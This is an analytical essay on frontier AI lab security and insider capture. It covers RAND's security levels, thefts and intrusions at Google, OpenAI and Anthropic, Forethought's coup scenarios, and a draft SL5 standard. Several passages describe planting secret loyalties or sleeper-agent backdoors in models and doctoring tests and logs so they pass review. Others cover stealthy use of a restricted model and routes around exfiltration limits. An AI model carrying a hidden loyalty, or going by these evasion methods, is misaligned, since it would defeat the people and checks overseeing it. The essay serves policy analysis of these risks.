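# Security and Secrecy at AI Labs and the Risk of Capture by Insiders

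## What AI labs protect, and from whom

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. These labs have things that rivals, criminals and foreign governments would like to steal, and their security teams try to prevent theft with ordinary measures such as locked buildings, encryption, background checks, and rules about what each employee may access. The access rules for the most capable models also determine who inside the company could misuse them and who would be in a position to notice. A lab that guards itself well against spies may end up with only a handful of executives or officials who know what its best systems can do and decide what to do with them.

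### What there is to steal

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), explains why a thief would want them, and much of the present discussion goes back to it. Building a leading model from scratch takes data, unpublished techniques and an enormous amount of computing. The reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a stolen model takes only some knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights, and the computing for its answers, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A stolen copy also lacks the company's monitoring and usage limits. The files run to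 terabytes, though, which makes their theft easier to spot.

Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model, are hard to protect because an important one may fit into a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel on this problem, reports that experts at a workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. These ideas are also valuable. According to the report, better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year.

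Stealing a model's weights gives a thief one finished model, while stealing training methods helps with every model the thief trains afterward, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use those methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole it before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model they built afterward.

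A lab also has to protect the integrity of training, which an attacker can compromise without stealing anything. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists malicious modification and sabotage as threats alongside theft. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model and left it dormant until a war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer, so the company has only a weak commercial reason to pay for prevention. The 2024 RAND study, which Nevo also led, deliberately left out integrity to concentrate on stolen weights. That was a sensible way to keep a large study manageable, but it leaves a gap, because the staff who run training are also best placed to tamper with it.

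### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. It catalogued 38 ways to get at model weights, including password cracking, bribery and armed break-ins, and built a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, so a system is at SL3 if it would probably stop attackers of the third class, whatever combination of locks and software it uses.

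| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has much less money and skill but starts with access |
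| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with techniques years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND's security levels do not account for insiders until SL3, the middle level, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. At SL3, the lab has to assume that an attacker may already be an insider, so it cuts the number of people with access to the weights, makes those who still have it work through software that hinders copying, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

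RAND offers its lists of measures as a benchmark and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts also agreed much less about what state attackers can do than about what ordinary criminals can do. So no lab can officially pass or fail, and informed people can put the same company at different security levels.

### Where the labs stand

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company was meeting SL3. The paper went online in July 2025, but its text dates from September 2024, and it makes the claim in a single sentence without evidence. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from the first half of 2026, rates the security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. It credits Anthropic with a few measures closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and capping the rate at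 which data can leave its network. It also lists lapses at Anthropic that count against a high rating. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through access it had given to a contractor, on the day of the model's limited release.

The labs do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

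In late 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. This is the best current assessment, but the sourcing is thin. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the grade to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* does quote a named source, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

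Anthropic's own statements are probably better evidence than the leak, since a company has little reason to understate its security. According to Gupta, Anthropic conceded in a risk report that August that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it did not believe any leading developer had sufficient protections. SL3 is supposed to cover insiders. How far Anthropic falls short of it depends on how sophisticated the insider is, but RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, which is a demanding test. "Just below SL3" therefore looks like the fairer description of these two companies in late 2026. The Financial Times grade does not cover the other labs.

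Nobody is near the top of the scale. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against a high-priority operation by a highly capable state. Rosen told the Financial Times that to move up the scale, the labs would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and limit employees' access, which would slow their work. These changes would leave fewer people with access than today.

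### Insider threat and insider capture

Security professionals use the term insider threat for harm done by someone with authorized access. They usually picture an employee acting against the organization, such as an engineer who sells a training method to a competitor or an administrator with a grudge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge insiders by whether the organization has approved what they do, so a person with legitimate access to a secret is a threat if they pass it to an unauthorized party. This test works because someone above the employee decides what counts as authorized.

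Insider capture occurs when a lab's leaders, or a small group inside it, use its models or their control over them to gain power that nobody granted them. For example, a chief executive could set the company's best model to work on finding compromising material about the legislators who regulate it. Limits on outgoing data would not stop him, because no file leaves the building. His access would be logged as authorized, and any security staff who questioned it would be questioning their own boss.

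Insider threats and capture by insiders can overlap. A researcher who secretly trains a model to favour himself is an insider threat in the ordinary sense and is also attempting capture. The practical difference is whether the chain of command would object if it found out.

Government officials could also carry out a capture if a state came to run or direct a lab. The security literature contains little about them. RAND mostly assumes that the state stealing from a lab is foreign, and notes that labs would find it much harder to protect themselves in a country whose intelligence services have a history of domestic operations.

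### Three ways that capture could happen

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which a small group or a single person uses AI to seize control of a state. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Historically, even dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Three risk factors could weaken that check.

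A lab's AI workforce could be loyal to the lab's leaders. Forethought imagines a lab that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that will follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers ask for the system to have ethical limits too, but management refuses, arguing that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out orders that a human engineer might have refused or leaked to a journalist.

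Another risk is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to serve a particular person or group. In one scenario, a chief executive tells the lab's AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which build it into the one after that. Eventually, an army uses robots that pass every test but answer to the chief executive. The mechanism is not pure speculation, since researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But this laboratory work is far from showing that someone could secretly control an army this way.

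The remaining factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable models. A chief executive or an official could demand sole use of the newest system "on security or productivity grounds", as Forethought puts it, and then have it plan a political campaign or break into military computers. A mild version of this already exists, because outsiders see very little of the models that labs run internally. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the most capable and least restricted models are probably among these, including "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safeguards and that staff use for testing.

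These scenarios are hypothetical, and all of them depend on AI far more capable than what existed when Forethought published in April 2025. But leaders with sole use of much better systems would probably have an advantage over everyone whose job is to check them, even if none of these scenarios would get as far as a coup.

That demand for sole use cites "security", which connects Forethought's worry to RAND's scale, because a careful security team would also recommend that few people have access to the best model. Forethought still wants labs to have strong information security, partly to prevent secret loyalties, and it wants that security to hold against senior executives. This seems right, because poor logs and loose permissions help both thieves and executives who want to alter a training run without leaving a trace.

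### Who can know, who can act, who can stop

It is therefore more useful to ask about each security measure separately than to ask whether labs should have more security or less. Does a measure that keeps out thieves also keep out people who could notice or block an abuse by those in charge? If so, could the lab get the same protection without that loss?

Answering this question requires counting the people who can still do each of three things: know what the model does and how the company is using it; run, change, copy or release the model; and stop such an action before it is complete. Someone who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others. For example, an employee who reads the usage logs may know exactly how the company is using the model but be unable to intervene, and a director who can block a release by refusing to sign may not know what he is being asked to approve.

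When a small bank keeps its cash in an open drawer, all ten employees can see the money, take it, or stop a colleague from taking it. The bank then buys a vault to keep burglars out, and only the manager knows the combination and keeps the record of what is inside. She is now the only one of the ten who can see the money, take it, or stop an employee from stealing it. If she steals any herself, nobody else will find out until a customer asks for it back.

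Now suppose the same vault has two locks, with one key for the manager and one for the head cashier. All ten employees can still see the daily count and press a button that freezes the door, but none of them can take money alone any more. The vault's steel is as thick as before. The drawback is that a burglar might bribe any of the ten to reveal the count.

Much of SL3 resembles that second vault, or could. RAND wants fewer people to have access to the weights, but a lab can restrict access without hiding from the rest of its staff what the model can do or who is using it. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely above all on compartmentalization, which divides a project into groups that may not share information with one another. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the number of people with complete knowledge. A lab can guard weights by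 limiting what people do, because weights are a file, but guarding a method means limiting what people know. In principle, a lab could hide how it trains a model and still tell all its employees what the model can do and what the company is doing with it. It is much less certain that compartmentalization would restrict only the first kind of knowledge in practice.

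## The case for heavier security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks far too many people know how the leading labs build their models. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a given breakthrough. He wanted the labs to vet those dozens, separate them from everyone else and monitor them intensively. His argument rests on four claims: states have much to gain from a lab's models and methods, they can steal them, the labs defend them badly, and nobody could hold a thief accountable.

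### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. He thought it might arrive around 2027. He conceded that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because a country that was well behind could use copies of it to develop the next model and catch up at once.

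He thought training methods needed protection sooner than weights, since the labs were already developing the ones they would use for AGI. He estimated that protecting these secrets was worth having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. He assumed that methods improve about threefold a year, which is close to the rate RAND reports. At that rate, a rival who misses two years of new methods needs roughly ten times as many chips to keep up, and one who misses four years needs a hundred times as many. By his estimate, American export controls on chips perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs, so leaking one year's methods would cancel out the effect of the controls. This assumes that the rival can't work out the methods independently, but competent engineers sometimes can, especially once they know that something works.

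To show what states can do, Aschenbrenner lists past operations in which intelligence services broke into iPhones using only a phone number, altered source code at Google, took 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and got into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no connection to outside networks. These operations are good evidence that a determined state can get into well-defended places, but weaker evidence that it could copy terabytes of weights without anyone noticing.

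He cited Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best protected of the labs but which rated its own defences at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and none of the cases described below is a leak on that scale, though a competent theft would not make the news. The labs' defences have improved since he wrote, if the Financial Times is right that OpenAI and Anthropic are now at SL3 or just below it.

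His last claim is that theft puts a powerful model in the hands of people whom no regulator or court can reach. A terrorist group or a rogue state could remove the safety measures and use the model to design weapons. This claim matters most for insider capture because it contrasts the thief with a lawful owner who can be held to account, but the chapter does not discuss whether a lab's own leaders would be. If AGI turned out to be as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, a board of directors might not restrain them much. That is no reason to welcome theft, which would leave the lab with its model and give a copy to a second unaccountable group.

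*Situational Awareness* also gives a historical example of secrecy working. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would probably work in a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard argued hard against publishing the result, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. The next year, a German physicist, Walther Bothe, measured graphite wrongly. He had no published figure to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb, which is a strong claim to base on one measurement. Still, the example shows how valuable one unpublished number can be. Szilard only had to keep the number out of the journals and did not have to hide it from the physicists working alongside Fermi.

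Aschenbrenner's own remedies go much further. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, "rigid information siloing", and approval by several people before any code runs, and he doubts that companies can manage all this without the government. The chapter lists these measures together because they all hinder spies, but they differ greatly in how well they would guard against insider capture. Siloing would restrain almost everyone except the chief executive, while approval by several people would restrain him as much as a junior engineer, provided the rule applied to him.

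### What the slowdown buys

The usual objection inside the labs is that heavy security slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that a lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, but that if every American lab accepted it, the country would keep 90% of its pace as an advantage over China instead of none.

Aschenbrenner's comparison favors heavier security because it assumes that everything leaks now and that nothing would leak afterward. If half of a lab's advances leak now, and heavier security would reduce this to 40% while slowing the lab to nine-tenths of its old speed, the lab makes 90 advances where it used to make 100 and keeps 54 of them to itself, a small gain over the previous 50. But if only 20% leak today and security would reduce this to 15%, the same slowdown leaves the lab worse off, with 76.5 advances kept to itself instead of 80. Aschenbrenner adds that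 a government will eventually force a crackdown, and that a lab will suffer less if it tightens security gradually beforehand. This is plausible, but the case for accepting the slowdown now still depends mainly on how much is leaking.

### Thefts and intrusions

The firmest case comes from Google, where a software engineer, Linwei Ding, was convicted of stealing trade secrets by a federal jury in San Francisco in January 2026. Prosecutors accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files over about a year while he secretly worked for two Chinese start-ups, one of them his own. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, the files included the building blocks of the data centres in which Google trained its models. He allegedly took them simply by copying the material into Apple's note-taking application, turning the notes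 into PDFs and uploading those. In 2024, Aschenbrenner cited the arrest as a sign of things to come.

OpenAI's best-known case is much less settled. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint, which says that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reported that, according to the FBI, this camera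 filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Nobody has established whether he was recording for anyone else. Prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh. They wrote in their filing that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. He is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

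The case that this was espionage has since weakened. Prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge, who had first held him as a flight risk, then ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have trade-secret material for his work, so this does not contradict the prosecutors' statement that they knew of no evidence of theft. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

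The charges do not yet support treating the case as a foreign threat, though Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, responded to the arrest by speaking of the need to protect American technology from such threats. If the allegations are true, they show how much a curious employee could find out. Reuters reported that, according to a court filing, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A security team would want to block such searches, but an honest employee worried about the company's negotiations with a foreign government would run the same ones.

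### Open code at OpenAI

A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express, gives the fullest account of how widely OpenAI shared its secrets internally. Five unnamed people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that employees had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

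Their main complaint was about a monorepo, a single large store of code. Anyone who could open it could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The code was dense and tangled, which may once have put off intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Research documents were also stored on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service.

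OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and has restricted access to sensitive work. It said that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate, tightly controlled stores, and that the monorepo contains neither the weights nor all of the code. This narrows the complaint but does not contradict the claim that staff could read a great deal. One source said that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, under a newly assigned executive. If that is true, management also thought that security needed a lot of work.

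In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he showed to some board members after an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says that the intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. This is a weak defence because, if the sources are right about what the intruder took, every employee could read details of the company's most important model.

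A later intrusion shows why wide access to code is a risk. Hacktron AI, a security company, said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks, so there is little reason to doubt Hacktron's main claims. If every engineer can read the code, a thief can steal it by breaking into any one engineer's account. SL3 is supposed to stop attackers much more capable than a team of three, although RAND's scale concerns model weights, and nobody claims that these researchers got near the weights.

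A similar claim about Anthropic remains in dispute. Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said in late October that it had got into Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact details and basic account records.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small number of companies and non-profits. In April 2026 a group gained unauthorized access to it without needing great skill. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to the company's services. The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named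 earlier models. They knew the pattern from a recent data breach at Mercor, an Anthropic supplier that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. The thieves had got into Mercor through a compromised piece of open-source software.

The group reportedly kept to harmless requests, such as building simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* reports that they had been using the model for about two weeks when Bloomberg published, and that they supported their story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to experiment and meant no harm. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a contractor's systems, and said it had no sign so far of any effect on its own systems.

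No one has reported a theft of the weights. But the group was able to use the model, which for many purposes is what a thief wants, and securing the weights would not have stopped them. If Bloomberg's account is accurate, it also suggests that someone with a plausible login and ordinary-looking requests could use a restricted model for days without anyone objecting. This should concern both people worried about hackers and people worried about executives.

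### How weak security helps a usurper

The strongest argument for heavier security as a defense against insider capture is that a careless lab is easy for its own people to subvert. To plant a secret loyalty in a model, someone has to slip examples into the training data, or alter the code that scores the model's answers during training, and get the change past whoever reviews it. The tests before release must miss the loyalty, which may require tampering with them too, and the logs must look normal afterward. In a lab with loose permissions and poor records, one well-placed engineer might manage all of this. If a second person has to approve every change to a training run, and nobody can edit the logs, the plotter needs accomplices, and any of them could refuse or talk.

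Weak protection of the weights also helps an insider who wants to seize power. A leader who wants to use a model for something his staff would object to can run it on the company's computers, where its use is recorded and colleagues may notice, or he can take a copy elsewhere. Controls on copying prevent the second option, as long as he cannot waive them.

Forethought wants strong security at labs for much the same reason. But the argument supports some measures much more than others, and the Reuters account of OpenAI, carried by The Indian Express, contains an example of each kind. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed environments, where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked. A plotter who could secretly alter a testing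 tool could help a doctored model pass. OpenAI says it now reviews its tools regularly, which doesn't weaken oversight of the lab, since a review means more people check the tools.

OpenAI's open monorepo made spying easier, but it also let engineers see what other teams were doing, and one of them might notice something strange in a training run. Probably few people read much code outside their own work, because the code was so tangled. But the AI agents that now make it easy for an intruder to search the code would make it equally easy for a suspicious colleague. If OpenAI closed the monorepo to most staff and improved nothing else, theft would become harder, but so would noticing an insider's attempt to subvert the company.

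### Whether secure labs would race harder

A lab that can't keep secrets gains little by getting ahead. Suppose an enormous effort would put a company twelve months ahead of its rivals. If they can steal its methods and catch up in one month, its lead lasts one month instead of twelve. Better security therefore raises the reward for sprinting, much as a patent raises the reward for inventing something. Critics can fairly object that this strengthens the motive to race. The effect would apply to governments as well as companies, and most of all to anyone who wanted sole use of the best model.

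Aschenbrenner replies that only a lab with a lead has time to be careful. A lab one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure that a very powerful system was safe, but *Situational Awareness* argues that theft cuts such a lead to one or two months, which is too short for the extra work. The leader also gains little by pausing if someone else is running a stolen copy at full speed. This seems correct, but a lead only makes caution possible, and the leader still has to choose it. Aschenbrenner complains in the same chapter that when the labs face hard choices about security, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail", and it is hard to see why companies like that would use their lead for safety.

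The labs' behavior so far is better evidence against the objection. They have raced hard for years with security that their own employees considered poor. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If leaks removed most of the reward for getting ahead, the labs should have been less eager to hurry. Presumably even a few months' lead brings in enough customers and investors to be worth the effort. Perfect security might make them hurry more, but probably not much more, because they already seem to show little restraint.

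Strict security rules for every lab would also slow them all down, partly offsetting the stronger motive. The effect on foreign rivals is harder to predict. A government that can no longer steal might fall behind and give up, or it might spend heavily on a programme of its own.

On balance, the objection is a poor reason to leave labs vulnerable to theft, but it does draw attention to what happens during the lead. If a lab paused for six months to make its newest system safe, its leaders would have sole use of the world's most capable model during that time. Better secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether safety was the real reason for the delay.

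## What defence against a foreign state requires, and who is still trusted

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe what a lab would need to reach SL5, the top of RAND's security scale. They have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, and they expect it to get more value from running its best model internally than from selling access to it. The lab's own staff would then be almost the only people using what may be the most capable model in existence.

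The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that started work in March 2025. About a hundred specialists, some of them from the labs, took part in the technical work, and the acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. By 2028 or 2029, the group wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

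The draft is version 0.1 and has no legal force. It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and it supplements an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST included it in the program for a July workshop, alongside a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

### Keeping the weights in

Thiergart and colleagues assume the attacker that RAND sets for SL5, a state operation with a thousand specialists, up to $1 billion and years to work. Such an operation can bribe an engineer, tamper with a chip in the factory, or pick up a computer's electromagnetic emissions. They therefore expect some defences to fail and add others as backup.

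The outermost defence is an air gap. The computers on which the lab develops, trains and uses its protected models have no connection to any outside network. They can still be in different places. An office in San Francisco may connect to a data centre elsewhere over an encrypted line, provided the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it. Data from outside goes first to a separate staging area, where software screens it for attacks on the models and people review what the software flags. The paper acknowledges that even the best screening available is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

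Inside this network, the weights stay in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a data centre. The lab may use the weights only there, whether to train the model, run it or study its internals. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, so the machine can check who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. Researchers cannot experiment in a live session there, as programmers usually do. Experiments that the AI writes run on confined machines outside the enclaves, so that people need not review every line first.

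The chips enforce part of this. Data stays encrypted until it is inside the chip, so an attacker who controls the server cannot read it. The chips also reject any firmware (their built-in control software) that the manufacturer has not signed. Chips now on sale do not yet meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

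The buildings follow the American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They have soundproof walls, shielding against radio emissions, normally no windows, and double-door entrances that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, and the rooms contain no cameras, microphones or videoconferencing equipment.

### Who may touch the weights

Every position in the company gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks to close surveillance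 of what custodians do on the protected systems. The paper acknowledges that a company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can. According to Just Security, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 offered labs help with vetting.

Even a custodian should not be able to do much alone. Under dual authorization, two approved people must consent to any sensitive action, and at least one must be a custodian if the action involves the weights. The lab can enforce this through its software or by splitting a cryptographic key between them. Two authorized people must also be present in the protected rooms at all times. Anyone below SenL-5 needs a custodian as a constant escort, and the lab logs everything the visitor does.

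The escort rule needs more work. The draft puts every terminal on the protected network in a room where the escort rule applies, so, taken literally, ordinary researchers could work only with a custodian beside them. A lab would have to promote most of its researchers to custodian, which would defeat the purpose of having a top tier, or hire custodians to escort the others. Perhaps a later version will confine the rule to the enclaves. The choice will affect how many people could notice an abuse.

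### How slowly a terabyte can leave

A hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave is meant to stop the theft of a model's weights if every other defence fails. It works because the weights are enormous and the model's answers are small. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if each is stored as one byte. Copying it would take about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second, but about 116 days at 100 kB per second.

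| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Text that can leave, at six bytes a word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB per second | 17 minutes | 170 million words per second |
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 170,000 words per second |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 17,000 words per second |
| 16 kB per second | 2 years | 2,700 words per second |

At 100 kB per second, about four thousand people could read the model's answers continuously, which is more than enough for a lab's staff. It might not be enough for large numbers of AI agents that send out code all day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as removing the model's written-out reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only the plan of an experiment and having less capable models outside carry it out.

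A real theft could be faster or slower than the table shows. If normal traffic ran at 100 kB per second and a thief had to hide in a tenth of it, the theft would take more than three years. But if the lab kept copies in four enclaves, each with its own limit, a thief with access to all four could take a different quarter of the weights from each and finish in 29 days. The attacker in the draft has years, so 116 days is not a comfortable margin unless somebody notices the leak before then. However, the limit only has to hold until the model is out of date.

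The standard lets each lab choose a limit that suits the size of its model and the threats it expects. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, part of a working copy from June 2026, still lists the threshold as unresolved. Leaving the choice to labs is reasonable, since a fixed number would soon be wrong for larger or smaller models, but it also lets a company raise its own limit when researchers complain that the connection is too slow.

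The limit also has a deliberate exception. A lab that needs to move more data out of an enclave than the limit allows must use encrypted drives, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The security of those transfers depends on people and encryption.

The bandwidth limit also cannot protect small files. A 10 kB description of a training method would leave the enclave in a tenth of a second, and a fifty-page plan for discrediting a legislator, about 150 kB, would take a second and a half.

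### A hacker, a spy and a chief executive

If a lab built all of this, an outside hacker would have no network connection to attack. The Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's code through employees' ChatGPT accounts would have failed here, because no such account leads to the protected network. The hacker would need the lab to bring in something compromised, such as a doctored chip or a poisoned dataset, and would then have to get the weights out through the narrow connection. A state might get in, given the doubts about data screening, and could then do more harm by sabotaging the training than by trying to steal the weights. The design still looks strong against theft from outside.

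A foreign agent on the staff has much better access than an outside attacker. If she were an engineer, she could not run her own code in an enclave or copy the weights without a custodian's consent, and even a custodian would need a colleague's help. An intelligence service with a billion dollars could perhaps recruit two people. Rotating these duties, as the NIST catalogue suggests, makes it harder for them to arrange to be on duty together. The agent would probably do better to steal training methods, which she can memorise.

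Dual authorization is a real obstacle even for a chief executive who appoints the custodians, the chief security officer and the people who sign code. If he wants a private copy of the weights, at least one other person has to agree, and several more would probably notice. Any of them might refuse or tell the board. But he chose them and can replace them, and the draft does not restrict his power to do so.

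To plant a secret loyalty in the next model, he again needs accomplices of his own choosing, who will sign the code and let the doctored training data through. The chip manufacturer's signature on the firmware is a rare safeguard controlled from outside the company, but it does not cover the training code, and the lab decides who signs that.

If he only wants to use the model, for example to write that fifty-page plan, very little would stop him. Under the draft, the company decides which actions need two approvals but is supposed to concentrate on the models and the keys that protect them, so an ordinary-looking request would probably not need two. A few security staff might see the exchange in a log, but their job is to look for theft. If one of them copied it to show a director, she would be breaking the rules, because the draft includes a model's outputs among the assets to protect. She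 also could not photograph the screen, because her phone would be outside.

A chief executive could also avoid most of the controls without breaking any. The draft protects "covered models", and the company sets the thresholds for which models are covered. He could leave a capable model off the list, and the lab could then run it without custodians or an enclave. The model would be easier to steal, which might deter him, but he might accept that risk if he planned to use it for only a few weeks.

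No clause mentions chief executives or directors. The closest is the rule that every position gets a sensitivity level, which must include the chief executive's. Read strictly, this means that a chief executive needs an escort to enter a protected room unless the company makes them a custodian. That restricts their movements much more than their power to give orders. The levels depend on a person's own access to models and critical systems, not on power over the people who have that access, so a chief executive could hold the lowest level in the company and still dismiss a custodian. The detailed definitions of the levels are left to a separate framework document, which would be the natural place to close this gap.

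The draft would also have the lab certify its own buildings, a task it gives to the chief security officer or a site security manager. Government bodies, by contrast, accredit rooms that hold classified intelligence. The draft lists among its open questions whether such self-certification provides "meaningful security assurance". When the threat is spies, the officer at least wants to keep them out, though he may be careless or overworked. When the threat is the lab's own chief executive, it matters much more whom the officer answers to.

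### Security that holds against the people at the top

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups instead treats senior executives as the most significant threat to a lab's security, because they may have, or demand, permissions that would let them tamper with a model or use one without safeguards. It concludes that security measures must be "robust to even the most senior insiders". A lab that fully followed the SL5 draft could still fail this requirement, because many of the draft's controls depend on decisions that the chief executive can make or reverse.

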